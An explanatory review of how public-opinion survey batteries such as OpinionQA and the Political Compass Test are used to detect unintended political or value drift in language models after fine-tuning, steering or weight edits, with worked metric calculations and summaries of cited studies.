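# Using public-opinion surveys to detect unintended opinion change in edited language models

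## How survey questions are used to check an edited language model

Developers often adjust a finished large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to change its manner. Suppose a developer makes a model more agreeable, so that it is warmer, more trusting and less argumentative, and intends no other change. Before release, she wants to know whether the model's views on gun law have also changed. One simple way to find out is to ask the model opinion-poll questions about guns before and after the edit and compare the answers.

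The deliberate change to the model is an *edit*, and an unintended change in its views is *drift*. The fixed set of questions is a *battery*, and each question or statement in it is an *item*. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing on language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat a model's personality or values as a systematic pattern in its responses, and take no position on whether anything like a mind lies behind it. "Views" can be understood the same way here, because the gun-law check only tests whether the pattern of answers changes.

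### Three ways to edit a model

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples. To make a model more agreeable, the developer collects prompts with two replies each, one agreeable and one cold, and an optimiser adjusts the weights (the billions of numbers that determine the model's output) until the agreeable reply becomes more likely than the cold one. The personality training in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) used preference pairs like these. Many developers freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter, a compact set of numbers that is added to them. Doubling the adapter usually strengthens the trait, and multiplying it by minus one tends to reverse it. With or without an adapter, the change applies to every prompt, including prompts about guns.

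Altering selected weights began as a way to correct facts. If the model names last year's president, the developer changes a few weights so that it names the new one, and hopes that everything else stays the same. MEND, one such method, computes how ordinary fine-tuning on a single question and its desired answer would change the weights, then transforms that into a small local change. Researchers write $f_b$ for the base model and $f_e$ for the edited one, and they require $f_e(x) = f_b(x)$ for every question $x$ outside the scope of the edit. Drift is any difference between the two models' answers to an out-of-scope question of opinion.

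Steering leaves the weights alone and intervenes while the model runs. As the model processes text, each of its layers passes on a long list of numbers, the hidden activations. The developer records these for agreeable text and for disagreeable text, subtracts one average from the other, and gets a direction $v$. During generation she adds a multiple of it back in,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the activation at the chosen layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found their directions by another route: they fitted a regression that predicts the trait scores of 406 fictional characters, Tony Soprano among them, from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. Once $\alpha$ went beyond 0.4 in either direction, the model produced gibberish.

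The most systematic study of side effects also concerns steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models along about fifty behaviours each and had another model score the output on 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect. The median of these was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, against about 0.007 for random directions, so the act of steering does not by itself explain the result. Similarity between two steering directions was a poor predictor of side effects, explaining at most 23 per cent of the coupling. On one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A better method, which tracks how the effect of steering passes through the layers, predicted the correct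 sign for 68 to 78 per cent of the major effects it flagged. That is accurate enough to help choose which side effects to test for, but not to replace testing. The six prompt sets cover vague requests, code, documents, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests, but none consists of policy questions.

### What a trait edit targets, and what its makers check

Personality traits and opinions are more closely related than the gun-law case suggests. In *Editing Personality For Large Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an early benchmark, PersonalityEdit, from 2,000 topics and three of the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Every question is about the model's opinion of a topic, such as the band Coldplay or the French city of Arras, and GPT-4 wrote the target answers. For Arras, the extraverted answer is an enthusiastic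 recommendation, and the neurotic answer is a remark that even beautiful places do not always bring happiness. Each edit targets one trait on one topic. It succeeds if the model's answer on that topic takes on the trait and its answers on the other topics stay the same.

In PersonalityEdit, the trait is an expressed opinion, and the benchmark already contains a test for drift. Mao and colleagues scored that test with "drawdown", which is computed from the probabilities that the edited model assigns to ready-made texts on the other topics. They came to distrust measures of this type because models edited with methods that scored well on probabilities struggled to write fluent sentences, and after MEND had edited Llama-2-7b-chat, only 29.8 per cent of the model's coherent replies showed the target trait.

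The models in that benchmark are obsolete, and so is the idea of editing a model's personality one topic at a time. Developers now mostly want a trait to show on every topic, which makes it harder to separate what should change from what should not. For example, a model edited to be more agreeable should discuss gun law more kindly without changing which law it favours.

After such an edit, researchers mostly check whether the trait took hold and whether the model became less capable. *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* tests the trait with a questionnaire in which the model rates how accurately statements describe it, and in one condition about half of that questionnaire was also in the training data. Frising and Balcells showed their model ten statements, five sociable and five withdrawn, and had it pick the five that suited it best. *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*,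 by Handa, Wu and colleagues, compares prompting, fine-tuning and steering of the Big Five traits, and also tests the model on MMLU (exam questions across academic subjects), GAIA (tasks for AI agents) and BBQ (a test for demographic stereotypes). Other trait-training projects add GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) checks its moral steering experiments with MMLU, the language test HellaSwag and ETHICS, a set of moral judgements with an answer key. None of these studies includes an opinion poll, and their benchmarks all rely on an answer key, which a question about gun law doesn't have.

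Some related studies do check for changes in opinion. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. They also tested the effects on other behaviours, using datasets that included TwinViews-13k, a collection of left- and right-leaning statements. Steering against hallucination shifted agreement with the left-leaning statements by amounts ranging from 25 per cent towards the right to 28 per cent towards the left, depending on the model. Either shift would be hard to guess from the purpose of the edit. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, deliberately edited values by steering along directions for moral concerns such as care and loyalty, and measured the effect with a moral questionnaire. Scores for general values and political ideology also shifted.

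The edit in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) targeted which sports teams a model supports, a subject even further from politics. One model was fine-tuned to support coastal teams and another to support southern teams, and both changed their answers to many political questions. The hypothesis was that each would adopt its region's politics, but neither did, and the two ended up much alike. Both were also somewhat less coherent than the base model, so some of the change may just be damage from the fine-tuning.

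### The instruments

The developer with the agreeable model could choose from at least seven sets of survey questions. People wrote all of the questions for other people to answer, and the sets differ considerably in the results they produce.

| Instrument | Intended respondents | Items | Answer options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US adults | 1,506 | mostly two to five, plus "refused" | distribution of answers per item |
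| GlobalOpinionQA | adults in many countries | 2,556 | varies by item | distribution of answers per item |
| Political Compass Test | visitors to a website | 62 | four, no neutral | two coordinates, −10 to 10 |
| 8 Values | visitors to a website | 70 | five, with neutral | four percentages |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | research participants | 30 | six | five averages |
| MFQ-2 | research participants in many countries | 36 | five | six averages |
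| Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-21) | the general public | 21 | six | ten value scores |

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a set of survey questions called OpinionQA. The questions come from 15 waves, dated 2017 to 2021, of the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of about 10,000 US residents whom the Pew Research Center polls on public issues. (The paper's text gives 1,498 questions, but its table of waves adds up to 1,506.) OpinionQA is the obvious choice here because 73 of its questions concern guns. In one of the gun questions, respondents rate how important it is for gun owners with no children at home to warn visitors who bring children that there are guns in the house, on a scale from essential to "should not be done".

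Pew wrote its questions for people with homes and families, so some don't suit a language model. Another gun question, for example, is about how many of the guns in your home are loaded. A model's answer to that is of no use to the developer, so she has to read through the items before using them. Santurkar and colleagues changed Pew's wording as little as they could while making each question self-contained, and they dropped questions whose phrasing depended on an earlier answer. For every item, they also supply the human answers, overall and for 60 demographic groups. They score a model from 0 to 1 by how close its distribution of answers is to a group's.

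Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) did the same for the world outside the United States in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. Their GlobalOpinionQA has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running academic project on beliefs across countries. One item is about whether employers should put citizens ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. The score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and those of a given country. This distance is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

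The Political Compass Test began on the web, outside survey research. Visitors choose between two degrees of agreement and two of disagreement with each proposition. One proposition is that globalisation should benefit people before it benefits multinational companies. The site then places visitors on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, but it does not publish how much each answer counts. Researchers like the test because it is short. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven models given 200,000 persona descriptions, which are prompts rather than edits. For *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), researchers fine-tuned several models on eight datasets and ran about 3,000 tests. Whether the training text was political made no significant difference to the scores.

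8 Values is a similar open-source quiz. It has a neutral option and reports scores on four axes: equality against markets, nation against globe, liberty against authority, and tradition against progress. A typical statement is that corporations are a worse source of oppression than governments. In the gun-law case, both tests could miss a change on a single policy because they combine dozens of answers into two or four numbers. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) used a similar four-axis test to audit seven commercial models, and warns that the audit cannot detect side effects outside the test's axes.

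**Moral and value questionnaires.** Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues wrote the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to study a theory that divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In half of the items, respondents rate how much a consideration, such as whether somebody suffered emotionally, matters to right and wrong. In the other half, they agree or disagree with moral statements. The score for each foundation is the average of its six items. For the revision, MFQ-2, Mohammad Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality, which covers the wish that everyone should earn the same, and proportionality, which covers the wish that hard workers should earn more.

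Shalom Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire uses one- or two-line descriptions of people instead of abstract statements. Respondents read, for example, about someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and mark how much that person is like them. The 21-item version, which the European Social Survey uses, measures ten values, including power, security and benevolence. Some people rate every portrait highly, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's overall average before comparing values. None of these questionnaires covers gun law. The developer could use them to find that the model's stated regard for authority had risen, but she would have to guess what that means for its views on guns.

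### Getting an answer out of the model

A person ticks a box. A model has to produce text, and there are three usual ways of turning that text into an answer.

*First-token scoring* takes the answer from the probabilities before the model has written anything. The prompt ends where the answer should begin, and the researcher reads off the probability that the next token is A, B, C or D. Santurkar and colleagues then rescale, so that the probabilities of the listed options add up to one:

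$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{\ell_A}}{\sum_{o} e^{\ell_o}},$$

where $\ell_o$ is the logarithm of the probability of option $o$ and the sum leaves out the option to refuse, which they report separately. Suppose the letters A to D get 12, 6, 2 and 10 per cent. They add up to 30, so after rescaling A stands at 40 per cent and D at 33. The other 70 per cent, which the model had spread over every other way to begin a reply, has disappeared. That is not a far-fetched case: for the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, the letters together received at least 30 per cent on average, and they regarded this as reasonable.

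First-token scoring also discards whatever the model would have written after the letter. Asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model tested by Durmus and colleagues chose D, "Depends on the situation", then explained that as an AI system it does not make moral judgements. First-token scoring would record only the D.

*Repeated sampling* needs no access to probabilities. The researcher puts the same question to the model fifty or a hundred times and counts how often it answers with each letter. This works on commercial models that show only their text, and on models that reason at length before answering. It discards the reasons, along with any reply that contains no usable letter, and it measures rare answers imprecisely. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, their model gave "a strong economy" a probability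 of 1.35 per cent. (Among Americans 41.2 per cent choose it, and among Russians 83.08 per cent.) A hundred samples would contain that answer once or twice. If an edit doubled its probability, they would contain it two or three times, which is too small a difference to detect by sampling but would be clear from first-token scoring.

In a *free-text test*, the model answers in its own words, and a person or a second model then classifies the stance. This preserves hedges, refusals to take sides, and answers the pollster did not think of, at least until the classification. The results can't be compared directly with the public's, because Pew's respondents chose from a list. The classifier also makes errors. Ong and colleagues had a second judge from another model family re-score part of their data, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93. That is reassuring, but the judges were scoring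 conversational behaviours, and a political stance may be harder to grade.

### The procedure

In the gun-law case the whole check comes to five steps.

1. **Choose items unrelated to the edit.** An agreeable model should give friendlier answers on trust and personal relationships, so a change on those items is no sign of drift. The gun items stay in, apart from the ones about the respondent's own household. The developer fixes the list before she sees any results.
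2. **Record the baseline.** She puts every item to the unedited model and stores the full distribution of answers, not only the most frequent one.
3. **Edit the model.**
4. **Ask again**, with the same wording, the same order of options and the same way of obtaining answers. Small differences matter here. In the experiments of *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), merely reminding a model that it was completing a political test moved most runs slightly towards the centre.
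5. **Compare item by item.** If support for stricter gun laws stood at 70 per cent before the edit and stands at 50 after it, that item is a candidate for drift.

The last step is worth doing even though one overall score is easier to report. The models with sporting loyalties changed on many political questions without moving in a clear partisan direction, and a single left-right score could have missed most of those changes. A candidate may still not be a real change of opinion, because an edit can also change an answering habit, such as a readiness to agree with any statement. An edit for agreeableness is likely to have this effect.

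Supporters of such comparisons say that polls provide carefully written questions on many topics, along with human answers to compare with the model's, and that a developer who doesn't use them is likely to miss drift. Critics say that when a model is told to choose a letter from a list, its choice reflects the format of the question and should not be read as an opinion. Others accept the answers only as a calibrated comparison between a model and its earlier version, and draw no conclusions from the absolute scores.

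## The case for survey questions as a check on drift

Supporters of survey questions start from the problem that drift is by definition unplanned, so a developer will find it hard to predict where it will appear. The developer who made her model more agreeable was worried about gun law, and she could have tested that with a dozen questions of her own. But an edit that doesn't affect the model's views on gun law may still change its views on trade unions, privacy or family life, and her test would miss those changes.

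Polling organisations have already written questions on many topics where an edited model's opinions might have shifted. The questions in OpinionQA fall into 23 broad topics and 40 narrower ones. Santurkar and colleagues prefer borrowing survey questions to writing new ones because specialists choose the topics and refine the wording until it is unambiguous, and because the multiple-choice format needs little change to work as a prompt.

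Survey questions are also useful because someone other than the model's editor wrote them. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They mostly used free-text prompts in categories they chose by hand, and they concede that their method can't detect a shift on a dimension they did not anticipate. A poll also leaves topics out, but there is no reason for them to be the same topics the editor overlooked.

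Because the questions are fixed and public, another laboratory can put them to the same model to check the result, and the developer can reuse them on next year's version. Others can also see if she drops the questions on which her model did badly. Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpinionQA is a probe and not a benchmark to optimise, since a perfect match with public opinion may not be desirable. The warning matters even more for drift, because a developer who trained her model to reproduce its old poll answers would learn nothing from asking the questions again.

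When there are thousands of free-text answers, the grader is nearly always another language model, which may have its own political lean. Graham and colleagues mention this risk for their free-text scores, where GPT-4.1 graded the answers of models fine-tuned from GPT-4.1. First-token scoring needs no grader, because the scores are calculated directly from the probabilities. If two people get different totals, they can trace the difference to a particular item and option.

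Human survey answers provide a scale for judging how much a model's opinions have changed. Without them, if a grading model's left–right score for a model falls from 0.54 to 0.50 after editing, it is hard to tell whether that is a large change. Santurkar and colleagues found that most of the nine models they tested were about as far from the American public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. They also found that all 60 of their demographic groups were closer to the general public than any of the models was. Readers can understand both comparisons without knowing what a Wasserstein distance is.

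Finally, the check takes little compute, because with first-token scoring the model reads each question only once. Assuming roughly 100 to 150 tokens per question, all of OpinionQA comes to around 200,000 tokens. Graham and colleagues report using about 199 million GPT-4.1 tokens for the main run of their free-text tests, including those used for judging. That run covered some twenty fine-tuned models and several prompted ones, so the two totals aren't directly comparable, but the free-text tests still used tens of times as many tokens per model. A developer could run the survey after every edit, including the ones she regards as harmless.

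### Representativeness and the partisan gap

Comparing answers item by item shows the developer where the model has moved. To say whether it has moved towards or away from a group of people, she needs a measure of how far apart two sets of answers are. The obvious measures look only at how much two distributions overlap, so they ignore how close one answer is to another. Suppose everybody in a group answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". These measures rate both models as equally far from the group, because neither overlaps with it at all.

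Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of work it takes to turn one distribution into the other, where work means probability multiplied by the number of steps it has to travel. For options in a fixed order there is a simple way to compute it. Write $F_m(k)$ for the share of the model's answers that fall on the first $k$ options, and $F_G(k)$ for the same share in group $G$. With $N$ options,

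$$W_1(m, G) = \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \left| F_m(k) - F_G(k) \right|.$$

The largest possible value is $N-1$, which occurs when the model puts everything on the first option and the group puts everything on the last. Dividing by $N-1$ brings every question onto a scale from 0 to 1. *Representativeness* is one minus the average of these normalised distances over all the questions in the set $Q$:

$$R_G = 1 - \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{W_1(m_q, G_q)}{N_q - 1}.$$

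A score of 1 means that the model's answers match the group's on every question. The calculation again excludes refusals because they have no place in the order. If the last option is a hedge such as "about the same", Santurkar and colleagues place it at the average position of the others. By convention, they also treat every step between neighbouring options as equal, so going from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as the same distance as going from "not much" to "not at all". Respondents may not see these steps as equal.

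The *partisan gap* is representativeness for Democrats minus representativeness for Republicans, $R_{\text{Dem}} - R_{\text{Rep}}$. A positive value means the model's answers are closer to those of Democrats. Zero means only that the two distances are equal, which can happen when the model's answers fall between those of the two parties or when they are far from both.

### One question, worked through

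In an invented example, a survey asks whether gun laws should be much stricter, somewhat stricter, kept as they are, or made looser. Democrats choose these options in shares of .50, .30, .15 and .05, and Republicans in shares of .10, .20, .30 and .40. Before the edit, the model gives the options probabilities of .60, .25, .10 and .05.

The model's running totals after one, two and three options, counted from the left, are .60, .85 and .95. For Democrats they are .50, .80 and .95. The differences are .10, .05 and 0, which sum to .15. Dividing by three gives a distance of .05 and so a representativeness of .95. The Republican running totals are .10, .30 and .60, so the differences are .50, .55 and .35, the distance is .467 and the representativeness is .533. The partisan gap is .95 minus .533, or .417.

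One edit could harden the model's view, so that it puts .90 on "much stricter" and .10 on "somewhat stricter". Another could damage the model, so that it picks an answer letter at random.

| Answers | Much stricter | Somewhat stricter | As they are | Looser | Rep. for Democrats | Rep. for Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | .50 | .30 | .15 | .05 | 1 | .583 | +.417 |
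| Republicans | .10 | .20 | .30 | .40 | .583 | 1 | −.417 |
| Model before the edit | .60 | .25 | .10 | .05 | .950 | .533 | +.417 |
| Model with a hardened view | .90 | .10 | 0 | 0 | .783 | .367 | +.417 |
| Model answering at random | .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 | .750 | .833 | −.083 |

The hardened model has gone from 60 per cent support for much stricter laws to 90 per cent, and the partisan gap has not moved at all. The reason is visible if the gap for one question is written out:

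$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \Big( \left| F_m(k) - F_{\text{Rep}}(k) \right| - \left| F_m(k) - F_{\text{Dem}}(k) \right| \Big).$$

Once the model's running totals are at least as high as the Democrats' at every point, and the Democrats' are higher than the Republicans', each term in the sum reduces to $F_{\text{Dem}}(k) - F_{\text{Rep}}(k)$, which does not depend on the model. Any further step to the left moves the model away from both parties by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change. In the table, both representativeness scores fall by .167.

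This matters in practice because tuned models often score at the end of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model trained on human feedback, typically gave one option a probability above .99. If a model already puts that much probability on the Democratic side of a question, the partisan gap can record a move to the right but not a move further left.

By the same algebra, the partisan gap on any question can't exceed the distance between the parties themselves, which is .417 here and close to zero where Democrats and Republicans answer alike. Many of the 1,506 questions hardly divide the parties, so an average gap of .05 across all of them should not be judged as if its maximum were 1.

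Random answering causes the opposite problem, a large change in the gap without any change of opinion. The damaged model ends up closer to Republicans than to Democrats only because the Republicans in this example are more evenly divided, so an even spread of answers resembles theirs. If the Democrats had been the more divided party, the same damage would have looked like a move to the left. Partial damage also changes the gap, which falls from .417 to .217 if the model gives its old answers half the time and random ones the other half. Looking at the two representativeness scores separately doesn't distinguish this damage from a real change of opinion, because a model that had adopted Republican opinions would also score lower for Democrats and higher for Republicans. The developer has to look at the distribution of answers itself.

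These two problems are reasons to report both scores alongside the gap and to keep the item-level answers, not to give up on representativeness.

### A test with economics and music

Graham and colleagues wanted to know whether training a model on a narrow and respectable subject would change its politics in general. They wrote 200 questions about economics, each with three sets of answers, right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced, all in dry academic prose. For a question about what determines the best tax base, the right-leaning answer favors taxing consumption and cites the cost of taxing capital, while the left-leaning answer favors taxing capital gains and wealth. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness without favoring either side. The researchers used a keyword filter and a manual check to keep out other subjects, and the material passed the provider's moderation.

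They also wrote 100 casual questions about music and two sets of answers, one in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country and the other in the voice of a progressive who listens mainly to pop, indie and hip-hop. When asked whether country or hip-hop is better, the conservative answers "Country every time" and the progressive answers "Hip-hop, hands down." The answers are often only a sentence or two long.

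Graham and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, separately on each set, with four passes over the examples. They named the resulting models Econ-Right, Econ-Left, Econ-Balanced, Music-Right and Music-Left, and tested each on all of OpinionQA with first-token scoring.

| Model | Rep. for Democrats | Rep. for Republicans | Partisan gap | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
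| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | .709 | .662 | +.047 | |
| Econ-Balanced | .724 | .690 | +.034 | −.013 |
| Econ-Left | .701 | .628 | +.072 | +.025 |
| Econ-Right | .710 | .703 | +.008 | −.039 |
| Music-Left | .696 | .620 | +.076 | +.029 |
| Music-Right | .619 | .677 | −.058 | −.105 |

Every left-coded model moved towards the Democrats relative to the Republicans, and every right-coded model moved the other way. The same happened with a second version of the economics answers, which Graham and colleagues rewrote in the chatty tone of an ordinary assistant. The gap was +.073 for the left-leaning version and −.002 for the right-leaning one. Their free-text tests showed shifts in the same directions.

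The largest change came from the smallest and least political-looking dataset in the table. Training on a hundred remarks about songs moved GPT-4.1 from the Democratic side of the scale to the Republican side. A human reader would guess how the speaker votes, since one of the right-coded answers recommends songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy". But the dataset contains no opinions about policy, and a developer who wanted a chatbot for country-music fans might well train on something like it.

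The usual capability tests would have missed the change in opinions. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, GPT-4.1 scored 94.6 per cent before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned versions Econ-Right and Music-Right scored 94.1 and 95.5 per cent. The survey questions detected the change, even though they were written years earlier for a different purpose.

The separate representativeness scores for each party are more informative than the gap between them. Econ-Right moved closer to Republicans, from .662 to .703, without moving away from Democrats, where the score went from .709 to .710. If the model had simply moved from left to right, the Democratic score should have fallen. But Econ-Balanced, a *control edit* of the same kind and size with neutral content, moved closer to both parties. Training on 200 dry economics answers seems to have made the model's answers more like everybody's, possibly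 because it spread its probability over more options, as people do, though Graham and colleagues don't report whether it did. Compared with Econ-Balanced instead of the original model, Econ-Right is .014 further from Democrats and .013 closer to Republicans, which is consistent with an ordinary move to the right.

A third of the fall in Econ-Right's gap needs another explanation, because the gap of the control, Econ-Balanced, also fell, by .013. The chatty version of the balanced answers left the gap almost unchanged, at +.046. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics lies to the right of GPT-4.1's starting point. If so, Econ-Balanced isn't a perfectly neutral control, and part of its fall may also be a real shift.

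Music-Right's gap is negative for a different reason. It moved only slightly closer to Republicans, from .662 to .677, but much further from Democrats, from .709 to .619. Its fit with the American public fell from .688 to .644, which could mean that it moved past the typical Republican position on many questions. Both left-coded models moved away from both parties, and further from Republicans than from Democrats. The hardened model in the gun example shows roughly the same pattern, which suggests that the gap understates how far these models moved. Econ-Left and Econ-Right moved by similar amounts in the free-text tests, but on the survey questions Econ-Right's change is one and a half times as large as Econ-Left's.

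The appendix reports these numbers without confidence intervals, so we cannot tell directly whether a change of .025 is larger than chance would produce. Graham and colleagues also trained only one model per dataset, and a second training run on the same answers might give different results. An average over 1,506 questions could reflect a few large changes or many small ones. Still, all six of the left- or right-coded models listed with OpinionQA scores, counting the chatty versions, moved in the expected direction. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, this would happen by chance once in 64 times. The six are not independent, because they share a base model and a set of questions, and some share training questions as well, so the result is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The −.105 for Music-Right would be hard to attribute to noise, but the difference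 between +.072 and +.076 for the two left-coded models is too small to be meaningful.

### Earlier comparisons

By then, researchers had been using polls for some years to compare models before and after training, mostly to study the effects of general-purpose tuning. Santurkar and colleagues, who were among the first, tested nine models, including davinci, which OpenAI had trained only to continue internet text, and text-davinci-003, which it had also tuned with human feedback. Davinci's answers were about equally close to those of liberals, conservatives and people who call themselves very conservative, with representativeness scores of .774, .773 and .772. Text-davinci-003 scored lower for all three groups, with .721 for liberals, .683 for conservatives and .661 for the very conservative.

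The fall in representativeness across all groups is consistent with the very concentrated answers of text-davinci-003. A model that gives one option nearly all the probability can't match any group, because people disagree within every group. The answers became both more concentrated and more left-leaning, and the representativeness scores don't separate these two changes. It is also uncertain whether human feedback was the only difference between the models, because their makers had published incomplete descriptions of them.

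Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, came closer to a before-and-after test. They picked nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, for which most of the intermediate versions were public. They could therefore compare a base model with its successors after supervised fine-tuning on example answers and after preference tuning on rankings of better and worse answers. From GlobalOpinionQA they kept the 245 questions asked in every one of the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. For each model, they computed its similarity to American answers and subtracted its similarity to each other country's answers. They based the similarity score on the Jensen-Shannon measure instead of the Wasserstein distance.

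The base version of Llama 2 was closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion by 0.3 percentage points, and the chat version was closer by 4.5. The American lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points, while Nigeria went from 2.5 points ahead of the United States to 3.5 points behind. The other models showed similar trends, and all of them switched from being closer to Nigeria to being closer to the United States. The gaps between the United States and both Germany and Australia changed little. Nobody had set out to move these models toward American opinion, so the change counts as drift.

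Some of the shift may reflect how the model answers multiple-choice questions rather than a change in opinion. A small base model with no training in answering questions may spread its probability almost evenly over the letters, which makes it resemble whichever country is more divided, just as an even spread resembled the Republicans in the gun example. If Nigerians were more evenly split than Americans on these 245 questions, a model that merely learned to pick a letter would seem to move away from Nigeria. Ryan and colleagues did not test for this. They also used models that other people had already trained, and they acknowledge that they can't say which part of the training was responsible.

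Editing a model to be more truthful is closer to the kind of change that concerns the developer, because honesty is a value that most laboratories want to strengthen. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. Reward models score text, and developers use the scores to train conversational models. The training data came from four collections of facts and falsehoods: material from Wikipedia, science questions, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 4,000 very obvious statements that the researchers had generated with other models. They trained reward models of three sizes on each collection, then had them score the 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements in TwinViews-13k.

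Left-leaning statements got the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the lean usually grew with the size of the model. Fulay and colleagues looked for simpler explanations and found little support for them. Explicitly political content made up about 2 per cent of one collection and less than 1 per cent of the others, and they had removed it before training. They also considered that false statements and right-leaning statements might share some feature of style, such as frequent use of the word "not". To test this, they trained a simple model that only counts short runs of words. It reproduced the lean for the obvious facts, but its results showed no clear relation to the lean for the other three collections.

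Some of the leftward lean in the truth-trained reward models may not be drift. If the evidence on a subject favours the left-leaning statement, as with climate change, a model that has learned to prefer true statements should score it higher. This is less convincing as a full explanation, because the lean was largest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and it reversed on taxation and the death penalty.

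GPT-3.5 wrote the statements in TwinViews-13k, however, and no human answers go with them, so the result shows which way the reward models lean but not how that compares with human opinion. A reward model's lean also may not reach the language model it trains. Ryan and colleagues had a reward model called Starling score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which one has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with the favourability ratings that Americans gave in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the language model trained with Starling did not share that ranking, and stayed close to the other models built on the same base. Ryan and colleagues' explanation is that questions about countries hardly came up during tuning, so Starling's preferences had little chance to affect the language model. The political lean that Fulay and colleagues found might also fail to reach the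 models trained with those reward models.

A more speculative worry is *subliminal preference transfer*: people who rate a model's answers may leave traces of their national outlook in their ratings, even when the conversations are neutral, and the model may then pick up that outlook. The evidence so far is thin. One informal experiment fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on about 600 neutral preference pairs from each of the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. On GlobalOpinionQA, the American and British versions were slightly closer to their own countries than to the others, and the Chilean and Mexican versions were slightly further away, but none of the four differences was distinguishable from zero. The American and British versions did differ a little in style, for example in how often they used colons.

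A null result like this mildly supports the case for surveys, because it shows that the questions don't show drift every time a model is fine-tuned. It is only weak evidence that the transfer never happens, since the model was tiny, the training data was scarce, and a survey that can't detect small effects would also have found nothing.

### How much of this concerns trait and value edits

Very little of the existing work edits a model's values and then gives it a questionnaire. Graham and colleagues trained on answers about particular subjects, some of which took political positions on economic policy. Santurkar and colleagues and Ryan and colleagues studied general tuning, which changes a model's manner, knowledge and habits of answering all at once. Fulay and colleagues targeted a value, but in reward models and without a poll. The moral steering by Yu, Yi and colleagues is the closest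 example.

The argument for polling a model after an agreeableness edit relies on an analogy with fine-tuning, and the analogy has some merit. After reading their models' answers, Graham and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning works partly by persona: the model infers from the examples what sort of speaker would give them, then answers as that speaker on everything else. An agreeableness edit trains a persona directly, so if the model associates warm and trusting people with certain politics, the edit could also shift its answers toward those politics.

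The personas in the music experiment already resembled political types, unlike an agreeable persona. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to speak like a classical-music snob, its free-text answers moved right on some topics and left on others. Training a model to be agreeable could have a similar effect, with changes on individual questions that cancel out in the partisan gap, or it could leave the model's politics unchanged. The economics and music experiments don't show which would happen.

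A survey check takes only a few hundred thousand tokens. It is worth running even if the chance that an agreeableness edit causes drift is small, provided that the developer can interpret the results.

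## The case against reading forced-choice answers as opinions

Suppose the developer asks her agreeable model a four-option question about gun law, and the letter for "much stricter" gets 60 per cent of the probability. Critics say she can't conclude that the model favours much stricter gun laws, because users don't talk to a model in lettered options. Someone who asks it about guns in their own words might get arguments on both sides, a polite refusal, or a case for leaving the law alone. The 60 per cent shows how the model handles a multiple-choice question, and she still has to find out what it would tell a user.

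This criticism applies when a researcher surveys one model and reports its opinions. Comparing two versions of a model raises different problems, since a distortion that affects both equally may cancel out.

### Making a model choose

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 12 articles that had by then used the Political Compass Test on language models. Ten of them used prompts designed to make the model pick one of the four options, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. Röttger and colleagues disagree with one article's description of this pressure as giving the model the freedom to show its biases. If researchers have to force a model to take a side that it wouldn't take by default, they have little reason to draw conclusions from its choice.

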